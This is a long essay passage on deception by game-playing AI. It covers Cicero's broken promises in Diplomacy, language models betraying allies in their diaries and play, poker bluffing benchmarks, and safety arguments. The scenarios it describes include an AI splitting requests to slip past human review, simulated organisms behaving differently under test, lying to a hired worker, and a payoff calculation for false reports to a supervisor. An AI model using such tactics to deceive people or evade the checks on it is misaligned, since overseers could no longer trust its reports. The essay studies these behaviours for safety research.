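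The detector also makes mistakes. Wongkamjan and colleagues had experts check 4,792 messages. The detector flagged 39 of them, and the experts agreed with 20, a precision of 0.51. It missed 8 others that the experts found, a recall of 0.71. The experts therefore found 28 cases where the detector flagged 39, so if its error rates are the same everywhere, the true rates are a little under three-quarters of those in the table. The experts' sample mixed messages from people and from Cicero, so we don't know whether the detector is equally accurate on both.

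Some of the detector's mistakes come from the parser. When Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if another player forced it out, the parser treated this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector reported a broken commitment. The detector also checks only promises about particular moves, so it misses false offers of alliance. It looks back only one message, so it misses promises that take shape over a long conversation.

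Several of the episodes above would not have been counted. The pact with Russia was about a relationship, and the remarks about the girlfriend and the missed message had nothing to do with moves. The promises to support England and to keep troops out of an area could have counted.

### People also change their minds

A broken commitment is not necessarily a lie, and Lewis's defence of Cicero depends on this distinction. People in these games often broke promises they had made sincerely. In one exchange, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy empty. The person playing France agreed, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy.

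In a sample of 1,611 messages written by people, experts judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had marked only 3 of those as lies. The experts missed another 72 messages that the senders had marked as lies. So an observer who compares words with actions is a poor judge of honesty, even with people, who can be asked what they meant.

Researchers can read Cicero's plans as well as its messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded 2,632 of Cicero's plans in these games and used them to measure persuasion, but they do not report how many of its 53 broken commitments to people contradicted its plan. That number would come closer than any transcript to showing how often Cicero's promises were false from the start.

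### Why players suspected Cicero

Players thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages (1,005 messages) were lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. The detector found only 53 broken commitments among the messages Cicero sent them. Even if the players had noticed all 53, about 95% of the messages they suspected would have contained no broken commitment that the detector found.

The human players were also poor at spotting each other's lies. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but the senders had marked only 5 of those as lies. People told 45 lies to one another, so they caught about one in nine.

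Some of the suspicion probably arose because players knew that programs were in the game. Their guesses about which players were programs improved from a score of 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, where 1 is perfect. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players communicated transparently, compared with 17% for the programs.

Cicero also contradicted itself for no purpose. In a test game against one of its developers, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice. Italy agreed, and Cicero then said it was not a fan of the move. The developer protested that Cicero had suggested it. Someone who had been warned about a negotiating program could easily mistake this kind of confusion for a trick.

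People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they believed it held no grudges. That belief was partly right, since Cicero did not plan around its relationships.

### How much the messages mattered

Deception works only if people believe it, and Cicero was not very persuasive. Cicero and people both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but people persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion more reliably than broken commitments, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72 for persuasion.

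In 180 games between copies of Cicero, neither Cicero's full English messages nor messages limited to game actions did measurably better than messages picked at random from old games.

But these games don't show how Cicero would do against people without messages. Meta's own simulations also suggest that messages mattered more. A Cicero that neither sent messages nor paid attention to them scored 10.5% against six ordinary copies, below an equal share of 14.3%. Against six programs that imitated people, a Cicero that sent no messages scored 13.7%, while the normal version scored 32.0%. Since such programs favour talkative players, this gap probably exaggerates the value of talking.

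Neither set of experiments separates Cicero's false messages from its honest ones, so they don't show how much it gained from the false ones. In another test game against a developer, Cicero, playing France, wanted Tunis, and Turkey refused to give it up. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey said this was impossible, Cicero laid out the moves that would win them, and Turkey gave in. Much of what Cicero gained by talking may have come from exchanges like this.

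### Rare in messages, regular in games

Striking transcripts are compatible with a low rate of broken commitments. If Cicero broke commitments in the league at the same rate as it did to people in the 24 later games, the detector would flag about 40 of its 5,277 league messages, and nearly 30 of those would be real broken commitments. That is less than one per game, but far more than Park and colleagues needed for their examples.

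However, turns in the league were half as long, the opponents didn't know about Cicero, and it was the only program in the game. Shorter turns gave Cicero less time to correct outdated messages, and it had more to gain from betraying opponents who trusted it. Either difference could have made the league rate higher.

The per-message rate also makes broken promises look rarer than they were, because most messages do not promise anything. In the human games that Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated to train their parser, about half of the utterances mentioned no planned move. An ally would want to know what share of its promises Cicero kept, but nobody has published that figure.

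Even that figure would not show when Cicero broke its word. DeepMind's Learned Deviator kept more than 99% of its agreements but still broke one when doing so helped it most. A player who keeps thirty small promises but breaks the one that protects an ally's capital has kept nearly all its promises and still ruined the ally. Those who call Cicero "largely honest" and Park and colleagues, who call it an "expert liar", are partly describing the same record with different weights.

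Some questions can't be answered without Meta's logs. Meta asked players for permission to publish their conversations with Cicero, so the public transcripts may leave some out. The transcripts also don't include the messages that the filters rejected, or what Cicero planned during turns when it sent no messages.

### Detecting a false offer

The detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built in 2025, described earlier, tries to catch lies by calculating what each player stands to gain or lose from an offer. In a test on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which were lies, it flagged only 20 messages. It was right about 19 of them and missed the other 61 lies. Two-thirds of the missed lies did not involve an explicit exchange of moves, so the detector had nothing to calculate. Its one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany stood to gain in the short term by betraying Russia,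 but kept its word.

Wongkamjan and colleagues gave a small version of Llama 3.1 the message, the board and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender. The model did much worse at detecting lies. It labeled 45.5% of the messages as lies, but fewer than one in ten of those were. It tended to label a proposal as a lie if it differed at all from Cicero's prediction, although a player usually has several reasonable moves.

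Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran their detector on the large collection of games Meta had used to train Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers agreed with 73% of the flagged messages they checked. The reviewers compared what the sender promised with what the sender then did, so they could not tell lies from changes of plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe the collection as containing messages from both people and Cicero, but give no separate figure for Cicero's.

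## Language models playing Diplomacy and poker without a planner

Cicero chose its orders with a planner and wrote its messages with a separate language model. Its transcripts show only the messages. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, can do both jobs. It can write out its reasoning in private before it sends a message, so researchers can compare the plans it wrote there with what it told an ally.

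### Letting any model play

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets any language model play Diplomacy without training on the game. The software describes the board in text and lists every legal move, along with the nearest enemies and supply centres for each unit. The models exchange messages, keep a private diary, rate every other player on a scale from enemy to ally, and then submit orders. Between 6% and 14% of their orders were illegal.

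In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Each model's score combined the years it survived and the supply centres it held, with a bonus for winning early. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives scores from August 2025. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 40.6, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The weakest model scored 29.4.

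### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out promises in France's messages, and a second copy judged whether France kept them in its next orders. Attacking after promising peace counted as a broken promise, as did failing to give promised help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall rate, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the highest, 51.2%.

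| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack, or to protect | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| To support another player | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

These rates can't be compared with Cicero's, which was a share of all its messages.

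Every model broke promises to act far more often than promises to leave another player alone. Duffy and colleagues think the models partly understood which promises would limit their freedom. Lack of skill could also explain the difference, because staying out of a fight takes none, while a supporting order has to match the supported move exactly. The models rarely gave supporting orders, and about half of those failed. Mistral-Small at first told its units to stay put 58.9% of the time, which would keep most promises of neutrality and break most promises to attack.

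The models may also have lost track of some promises. They were told they would not see the full negotiation log when choosing orders, so anything they left out of their own summary could be lost.

The broken promises of peace are harder to excuse, and Kimi-K2 broke about half of its promises in that row, though the judging was rough. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three settings, and the runs agreed 84% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o was fairly consistent, but not that a person would agree with it. Experts often disagreed with the detector used on Cicero's games.

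### Private plans and public promises

After each negotiation, the software asks the model to record the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". The answer directly records whether the model planned a betrayal, but the question also reminds the model that it could break its word.

In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, gave Italy an ultimatum in fall 1906. If Italy pulled back two armies, France would move an army into Tuscany, next to Rome, and discuss a demilitarised border. Otherwise France would attack. Italy complied. In spring 1908, Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. It then invaded. The entry shows that the attack was deliberate, but only the diary from 1906 could show whether Kimi-K2 was already planning it when it offered peace.

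An older example comes closer to recording an intention to mislead. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), copies of GPT-4 played one another. France and Germany each offered England an alliance against the other, and England wrote privately that it would "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a surprise move against Germany in case it was needed.

In June 2025 the technology publication Every ran public games among 18 models, seven at a time. Every's *AI Diplomacy* reports that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory. Similarly, Duffy and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4, unlike other models, did not rate its rivals as increasingly hostile as it gained territory.

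Every reported that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". The models were commercial products that did not train on these games, so they already had this behaviour before they played. It is unclear how much deception helped o3. When Duffy and colleagues switched off all messages, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory.

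In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 gave it up although it could have defended it. Russia took the city, moved on Ankara and eliminated Turkey by the fall of 1905. In its last messages, Kimi-K2 asked o3 to keep its word and passed on information about Italy's plans. *Democratizing Diplomacy* treats the contrast with the Italian game as a sign that Kimi-K2 assessed its opponents. But there was only one game of each kind, and Kimi-K2 played a different country in each, so its position on the board could explain the contrast equally well.

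Duffy and colleagues also ran an experiment in which every other power opposed Turkey, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over using an assigned method. When told to lie, it improved another player's attitude 11% of the time. Inserting a fake command from an administrator worked 31% of the time, and reasoned argument hardly ever worked. All the targets were copies of Mistral-Small, so these figures mostly measure how easily that model is swayed.

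### What the models brought to the game

Diplomacy is famous for betrayal, and people have written about the game for decades, so a language model has probably read strategy guides and game reports in which a player makes someone a promise and then betrays them. It could reproduce the pattern without working out that betrayal helps it win. Every opens its account with a message from DeepSeek's R1, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", and describes R1 as embracing role-play. Lacort and Alfaro wrote in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play* that the models' apparent personalities "reveal more about us than about them".

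The prompts also favour winning over keeping promises. The standard one gives the goal as "world domination" and tells the model to expand aggressively, and a later one says that only 18 supply centres will do. Neither tells the model to lie. When Duffy and colleagues made the prompts more aggressive, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that told units to stay put fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, and Devstral-Small's wins rose from 3 games in 10 to 9. They did not compare how often the models broke promises under each prompt. Since wording changed play this much, a betrayal rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

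### Rewarding peace

In Welfare Diplomacy, Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules so that each player earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its armies and fleets. A player with five centres earns nothing that year if it has five units, and five points if it has none. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no outright winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

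All seven players can therefore gain by disarming, but a player can still profit by attacking a disarmed neighbour. Suppose everyone has five centres and no units. One player builds three units, losing 3 points that year, then takes two undefended centres and disbands. It earns 2 extra points in every later year, so it recovers the loss within two years unless somebody retaliates. Mukobi and colleagues proved that early disarmament can be an equilibrium on a simplified board if the other players punish anyone who attacks.

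The models captured far fewer centres from one another under the new rules than in standard Diplomacy. Mukobi and colleagues read GPT-4's private reasoning in five of the welfare games and found no plans to attack and no alliances against a third player. In standard games, GPT-4 wrote of "subtly manipulating the board" and of playing along with allies.

Even in the standard games, GPT-4 deceived in an odd way, often telling its victims about an attack in advance and describing it as defensive. Playing Austria, it told Russia that Galicia, a border province, would be a demilitarised zone, while ordering an army into it. Mukobi and colleagues call this a clear lie. But in the same message, GPT-4 announced that another army was moving into Ukraine, a Russian province, which was the more threatening move.

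Mukobi and colleagues counted captured centres, not false statements, so it is hard to say how much deception remained in the welfare games. The games they describe show little sign of it. The payoffs may not be the only reason, since the new prompt explained the rules in terms of welfare, and the models kept talking about peace and citizens' welfare even when doing so was plainly against their interests.

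To test this weakness, Mukobi and colleagues added a player that behaved like GPT-4 until the others had disarmed, then switched to a program trained for conquest. A single such player could profit. After Germany had taken one of England's home centres, England wrote that it was heartening to see all powers "upholding non-aggression pacts". A player weighing the payoffs would have defended itself. Mukobi and colleagues had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than the trained program.

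### Asking for honesty

Researchers also test the models by changing what they are allowed to say. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompts alone turned cooperative negotiators into adversarial ones. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (June 2026) tested the effect of permitting lies in a game about sustaining a shared environment. Agents announced what they would do next, and 44% of the announcements proved false when the rules did not permit lying, compared with 65% when the rules did. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another.

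That study counts every mismatch as a lie, so its figures include sincere plans that changed and threats that an agent never carried out. Still, withholding permission to lie clearly did not make the agents honest. Instructions can have more effect, as in the catering contracts described earlier, where telling models to comply or rewarding them for it made breaches much rarer but did not end them.

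Abstract games lack Diplomacy's reputation for treachery. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026) had nine leading models publicly announce a move and then choose one, in six simple games with fully stated payoffs and three to ten players. It lists every possible set of announcements to identify each chance to gain by breaking a promise, and who would benefit. The models readily broke promises out of self-interest.

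*When Agents Lie* (July 2026) adds a private planning stage to repeated games in which agents make promises. This stage makes it possible to distinguish premeditated deception from a later change of plan, as Cicero's logs would. The paper also cites earlier evidence that private deliberation makes strategic deception more common, so reasoning before acting may partly substitute for a planner.

### Poker against a program close to equilibrium

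Poker allows a direct test of how much reasoning helps. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools, has a program that plays close to equilibrium. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (March 2026), Provost, Ilenic and colleagues had language models each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against it, with the same stack sizes as in Libratus's match, and corrected the results for luck with AIVAT.

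| Player | Result (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −575 |
| A program that always folds | −646 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |

GPT-4 would have done better at poker by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost no faster than Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, did in 2022, when it lost to GTO Wizard's program by 194 mbb/game. Models released since March have probably narrowed the gap further.

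Switching off reasoning more than tripled GPT-5.4's losses. In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, the blogger weyxie likewise found that models came closer to equilibrium on one late-round decision when they reasoned for longer. A language model without a planner may therefore still plan by working through what the opponent might hold and how they might reply, which is a loose form of run-time search in words.

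### Bluffing one hand at a time

Pluribus computed a strategy for every hand it could hold, then played the one for its actual hand. Provost and colleagues found that language models seem to choose their actions based only on the cards they have. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it re-raised with only its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold to every re-raise, much as a player holding Q in Kuhn's game should fold to someone who bets only with K.

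In another hand, Claude Opus 4.5 held a worthless nine and seven. It considered bluffing but checked, partly because it had "no showdown value". In von Neumann's model, those are the hands to bluff with. Claude had also misread an eight on the table as a king and thought another card was to come. Even GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands.

Provost and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark understates how much a player loses by bluffing too rarely, because GTO Wizard's program does not adjust to the way others play. Baby Tartanian8, the program Libratus was tested against, did not adjust either.

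Other models bluff too much. According to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*, Grok bluffed often, ran its bluffs into strong hands and still finished third. Rankings don't show whether a model bluffs correctly, either in tournaments like this one or in benchmarks such as Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, in which 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. A model can win by exploiting weak opponents. Its bluffing rate wouldn't be enough to judge it either, because the right rate depends on the size of the bet.

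The models' explanations of their bluffs are also unreliable. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested older models on simpler poker games in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* and found that their actions sometimes contradicted their reasoning. One small model correctly explained why it should fold and then raised. Diplomacy diaries could contradict the models' actions in the same way, so a written plan to betray is good evidence of intent only when the orders match it.

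*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, August 2026) argues that human writing is a poor source for learning balanced bluffing. Forum posts and coaching examples explain memorable hands and recommend a single action, while an equilibrium strategy requires taking each action with the right frequency across all hands. A model trained on poker forum posts learned the vocabulary and some rules of thumb but not the underlying logic.

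They then gave eight language-model set-ups short rules extracted from a poker solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. The average distance between the models' action probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100, where 0 is a perfect match. The models also picked the solver's most frequent action 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. Dai and colleagues similarly got their best results by letting a model consult a solver during play. In both cases, the solver rather than the language model did the equilibrium calculation that made play better balanced.

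## Two readings of the cases: search found deception, or the game supplied it

A poker solver finds bluffs by calculating what each action would earn. Several writers on AI safety think the main reason to fear advanced AI is that it will search in a similar way for actions that achieve its aims in the world, and will find deception whenever deception works. Critics reply that poker and Diplomacy reward deception, so we can learn little about anything else from programs trained to win at them.

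### Why search is supposed to be dangerous

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn as brains do, makes the argument plainly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. An AI that could build up a company over several years, or invent a new science, would not do so by acting at random, so something must explain how it picks its actions. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. Either the AI copies what skilled people would do, or it has goals and searches for actions that achieve them. He calls the second kind of AI consequentialist, a category that includes programs that plan at run time and programs whose training rewarded results.

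A search for results will use any available means unless the programmers find a way to exclude some, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to do that reliably. An AI that learns by reward may learn that "it's bad to get caught lying" when it was meant to learn that lying is bad.

Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the leading AI companies' safety plans, explains in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) why training against deception might fail. In his story, an AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that resembles deception. Long instructions cause long delays because people stop to review them. The AI notices the delays but can't think about how to avoid review.

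The AI treats the delays like any other obstacle. One of its general methods is to restate a hard problem in abstract terms and solve that version, so it draws a network in which some of the points represent the operators and the numbers on the links represent how carefully each one checks. It searches the network for the best route, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first. The plan gets past the reviewers, although the AI never had a thought that would have been recognised as deceptive in training.

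Soares calls the story fanciful but uses it to make a general point. The methods involved are useful and harmless on their own, so developers can't remove them without crippling the AI. Deceiving the operators would still help the AI, and a good general problem-solver tends to discover such facts.

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would evade its training in such an exotic way instead of a mundane one. Xu also said that most people who want honest AI plan to train it to report its reasoning faithfully, not just punish deceptive behaviour. Soares answered that, as the AI became more capable, shallow training in honest reporting would break down in the same way.

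Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, has argued that an AI that only wrote plans for people to carry out would be little safer than one that acted on its own, if the plans were powerful enough to matter. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly argues that the danger comes from the search for powerful plans rather than from whoever acts on them, because it is hard to specify a search that leaves out the deadly ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay responding to the book, is less pessimistic. It argues that developers don't need to build an AI with long-term aims so good that people would be happy to see it pursue them to the limit.

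### The case that an optimizer found it

Nobody told Libratus to bluff or Facebook's bots to feign interest in worthless books. DeepMind's researchers did allow the Learned Deviator to break agreements, but it waited until late in the game to do so because that won most often. When the survey came out, its first author, Peter Park, said in Scimex's *Byte-size lies* that AI systems generally deceive because deceiving proved the most effective way to succeed in training. Park also acknowledged that developers do not confidently understand what causes such behaviour.

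The survey by Park and colleagues includes a similar case from the video game StarCraft II, in which players see only part of the map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned to send troops somewhere as a distraction without intending to attack there, and it defeated 99.8% of active human players.

The survey also describes a case with no opponent. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and rewarded it when people watching through a camera approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to have grasped the ball without touching it. The program had no information about the people or the camera, but rewarding it for their approval was enough to produce this behavior.

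Cicero is the most telling case for people who blame the optimizer, because its developers tried hard to make it honest. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Cicero exploited a loose rule. Its messages had to match its plan when it sent them, but it could drop the plan a minute later. The precise goal of winning therefore prevailed over the vague rule.

The essay illustrates the difference between lying and changing one's mind with two prospective flatmates. One has already signed for another flat but lets you go on thinking you will live together. The other signs a lease with you in good faith and is then offered a dream job in another town. Only the first has deceived you, but you would still expect the second to tell you promptly that their plans had changed, and Cicero had no mechanism for doing this.

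Optimization explains Cicero's broken promises, since its planner dropped promised orders whenever other orders scored sufficiently better. There is much less evidence that optimization produced its lies. Its language model learned to imitate people and never practised getting false statements past the filters. The value filter chose among messages by their expected effect on the game, but it could only discard messages the language model had already written. It is therefore misleading to say that Cicero gamed its honesty rule.

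### The case that the game supplied it

When the journal *Patterns* published the survey in 2024, several British academics responded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* (2024). Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds agreed that the systems deceive under the survey's definition, but found this "entirely unsurprising", since deception is a key part of playing such games well and the text that language models learn from is full of it. Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London said the systems were doing what people had designed them to do, which was to perform well in settings where deception can help.

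Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh pointed out that bluffing in poker and backstabbing in Diplomacy are within the rules, and that players know they may be deceived. Rovatsos also objected to words like "betrayal", because a program optimises with whatever options it has and has no concept of deceiving anyone. On this view, designers who want to avoid deception must remove it as an option. A program could still meet the behavioural test of intent that Sahbane and colleagues use, which doesn't require a concept of deception.

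Others have found the results equally unremarkable. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a forum post, attributes Cicero's abilities, including deception, mostly to reinforcement learning on a game in which they are useful. This explains the poker programs' bluffs and AlphaStar's feints well, but Cicero did not learn to talk by reinforcement learning. Its false excuses more likely came from the people whose messages it imitated. Either way, the deception came from Diplomacy, whether from its payoffs or its players. Simon Bain, a software executive quoted in Live Science's *'Master of deception'*, went further and said that AI systems deceive because developers design and train them to. That is wrong about Cicero, whose developers built several safeguards against lying.

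Meta's position is closer to a denial than to this argument. It called Cicero largely honest and described its betrayals as changes of mind. Chavez Heras found this more troubling than the play, and asked whether the system trained to excel at a game was more deceptive than the company that tried to persuade people the system wouldn't lie to win. *We need to talk about Cicero* similarly treats lying in such a game as at worst banal, but calls explaining the lies away terrible safety practice. However, Meta's paper did concede that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans.

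People who join a game of Diplomacy consent to playing with others who may lie to them, but Cicero's opponents in the league did not know that one of those players was a program. Rovatsos thinks people should always know when they are dealing with an AI.

Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham said the survey gave too little detail to show whether the systems had exceeded their limits or the limits were too imprecise. Cicero's published design suggests that the limits were the problem, because they allowed it to abandon promises and its filter let some contradictions through.

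### Deception can pay outside games

Soares also says that deception comes from a fact about the world, that deceiving others is useful, rather than from a trait of the AI, so attributing the deception to the game doesn't answer him. The disagreement is about how much of the world resembles poker. Deception can be useful wherever one party has information that another lacks and their interests conflict, as in many markets and negotiations. A person selling a house, for example, knows more about its faults than the buyer does.

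In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* (2024), Byrnes imagines an AI that receives a reward whenever its bank balance rises. If its training worked well enough, the AI would start sending fraudulent emails to trick people into wiring it money. It wouldn't need to know that it was an AI or was being trained. Byrnes says this kind of deception need not be catastrophic.

People who supervise an AI can also be in the position of a poker player who is deciding whether to call. Suppose an AI knows whether it has completed a task, but its supervisor sees only its report unless they spend time checking. The AI scores 1 if the supervisor accepts a report of success, 0 if it admits failure, and −3 if the supervisor catches it in a false report. If the supervisor checks a fraction *c* of the reports, a false report earns on average

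(1 − *c*) − 3*c* = 1 − 4*c*.

Lying is therefore worthwhile unless the supervisor checks more than a quarter of the reports. If a check catches a false report only half the time, the supervisor has to check more than half of all reports.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes something similar in an experiment with simulated organisms. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from replicating faster and faster. After each mutation, the program tested the mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment and started again outside it. The post attributes the deception less to the organisms than to their environment and the way Ofria policed it. His safety test rewarded deception even though he had not set up a contest that rewarded bluffing.

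But if payoffs produce deception, changing them can remove it. Players have no reason to bluff in Kuhn's game once the cards are face up, and GPT-4 made far fewer attacks in Diplomacy when the rules rewarded disarmament. Soares lists two possible solutions, and the first is to build an AI whose aims deception would not in fact serve. The second is to make sure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that reveals the benefits of deception, which Soares thinks would require a deep understanding of how it thinks. Much of the everyday work people give to AI may already meet the first condition, because the AI is rewarded for the results the user wants.

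Researchers could measure how much the payoffs matter by giving one system the same instructions in games that differ only in how far the players' interests conflict. In one version, the hidden information should be whether the system has done its work properly. They would compare its statements with its private records and count the false ones. The experiments with disarmament came close to this design, but the researchers changed the prompt along with the payoffs and counted captured territories instead of false statements.

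### Whether deceptive skill carries over

Libratus can only choose bets and DeepNash can only move pieces, so neither could deceive anyone outside its game. A comment on *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* makes this argument about chess. An AI that optimises within a chess game may reliably choose strong moves and still make no effort to avoid being switched off. Byrnes agrees that ruthless programs are fine for playing chess or designing chips, so the disagreement is about general-purpose systems.

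Cicero was a step towards such systems. Bakhtin and colleagues open their paper by describing agents that can plan, coordinate and negotiate with people in natural language as a major long-term goal of the field. But Cicero's planner worked only with Diplomacy orders, and its language model had specialised in Diplomacy conversations, so it could not have negotiated something outside the game, such as the price of a house.

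General language models can carry deception into games. The models in Every's tournament lied in Diplomacy games they had not trained on. Such models also deceive outside games. In one test that Park and colleagues describe, GPT-4 had to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A human evaluator had given it hints during the task but had not suggested lying. These cases don't show whether practising deception in one setting makes a model more deceptive in another.

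In Soares's story, the AI had no practice in deception. It learned to solve problems as networks from strategy games and from routing traffic through computer networks. So a model could learn to plan around obstacles in honest tasks and later use that skill to get around its supervisors.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities with three copies of one language model. Researchers would train one copy by reinforcement learning to win at Diplomacy or haggling, where deception helps a player win. They would train another for as long on chess, where players can hide only their plans. The third would get no extra training. The researchers would then give all three the same unrelated tasks, some of them impossible, and check whether each copy reported its failures.

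If the Diplomacy copy lied more than the chess copy, the habit of deceiving would have carried over from the game. If both lied more than the untrained copy, the cause would be training to win in general, as Byrnes's argument suggests. If all three were equally honest, that would be good evidence for the view that deception in games stays in games.

### Stored policies and planners

Byrnes thinks that present-day language models are mostly safe because they get nearly all their abilities from imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) illustrates this with invented numbers for the chance that a model gives a correct answer when someone asks for a difficult proof:

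| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict human text | 0.1% |
| After training on people's or an AI's judgements | 1% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

On a logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for about 95% of the improvement in this example. Byrnes argues that a model that imitates friendly people will usually stay friendly when circumstances change, because people do. Training on judgements of its answers makes the model friendlier, but it can't distinguish real friendliness from pretence, so the ratio between them stays the same. Training on checkable tasks rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating, and Byrnes expects it to make the ratio worse.

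A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay replied that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, which makes it less certain that imitation still supplies most of their abilities. The commenter also suggested that a model could learn to pursue aims as people do, social instincts included, and so become more capable without becoming ruthless. By contrast, Jeremy Gillen used to think that a model trained mostly by imitation would probably stay safe after a little further training, but now thinks this was wrong (*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*).

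The games show that a program can deceive without planning at run time, so this debate is not about whether it plans. Cepheus and DeepNash bluff from stored policies, and Ofria's organisms fooled their test without planning. In each case, a selection process that favoured results had already found the deception and stored it. Imitation does not guarantee honesty either. Byrnes's 2024 post lists it as one of three routes to deception, since people sometimes deceive one another. The other two are training in an environment that includes people and training on people's judgements.

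One reason to think run-time search is worse is that it could discover new deceptions after training. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes agents that learn to deceive by trial and error from agents that model how their victims draw conclusions, and notes that the trial-and-error agents can be easy to trick. It counts Cicero among the trial-and-error agents, which is debatable because Cicero predicted what other players would do after each conversation, although it did not model their beliefs.

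Changing the rules of poker shows the difference between a stored policy and a planner. Suppose the last bet is always half the pot. By the formula used for Libratus, a quarter of those bets should be bluffs. If the organisers raise the last bet to the whole pot, the share should rise to a third. A planner given the new rule will calculate this during the hand and bluff more, while a stored table will keep bluffing at the old rate. If the organisers instead forbid players to fold, the planner will stop bluffing at once, but the table will continue even though its bluffs can no longer work.

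A planner therefore adjusts to changes in incentives, which makes it more dangerous than a stored policy when a new opportunity to deceive arises, but easier to correct when people can remove the opportunity. Ataraxos, the Stratego program that can play with or without search, would be a good test case. Researchers could change a rule after training, give the search the new rule, and count each version's bluffs.

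Developers can also restrict a planner directly, as DeepMind did by limiting its honest negotiators to moves that their agreements allowed. This is easy in Diplomacy because every order comes from a list of legal moves, and a program can check each one against the agreement. Soares's laboratory story has no such list, and waiting for a certain weekday and sending a few small requests would not look forbidden to anyone who had not understood the purpose.

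### What honesty costs

*We need to talk about Cicero* argues that, other things being equal, a Diplomacy player who deceives now and then will do better than one who never does. It infers from Cicero's many wins that the program's mixture of honesty and deception must have been close to the best one. That doesn't follow, because nothing in Cicero's training adjusted its messages to make it win more. Cicero might have won as often with more honest messages, or more often with less honest ones.

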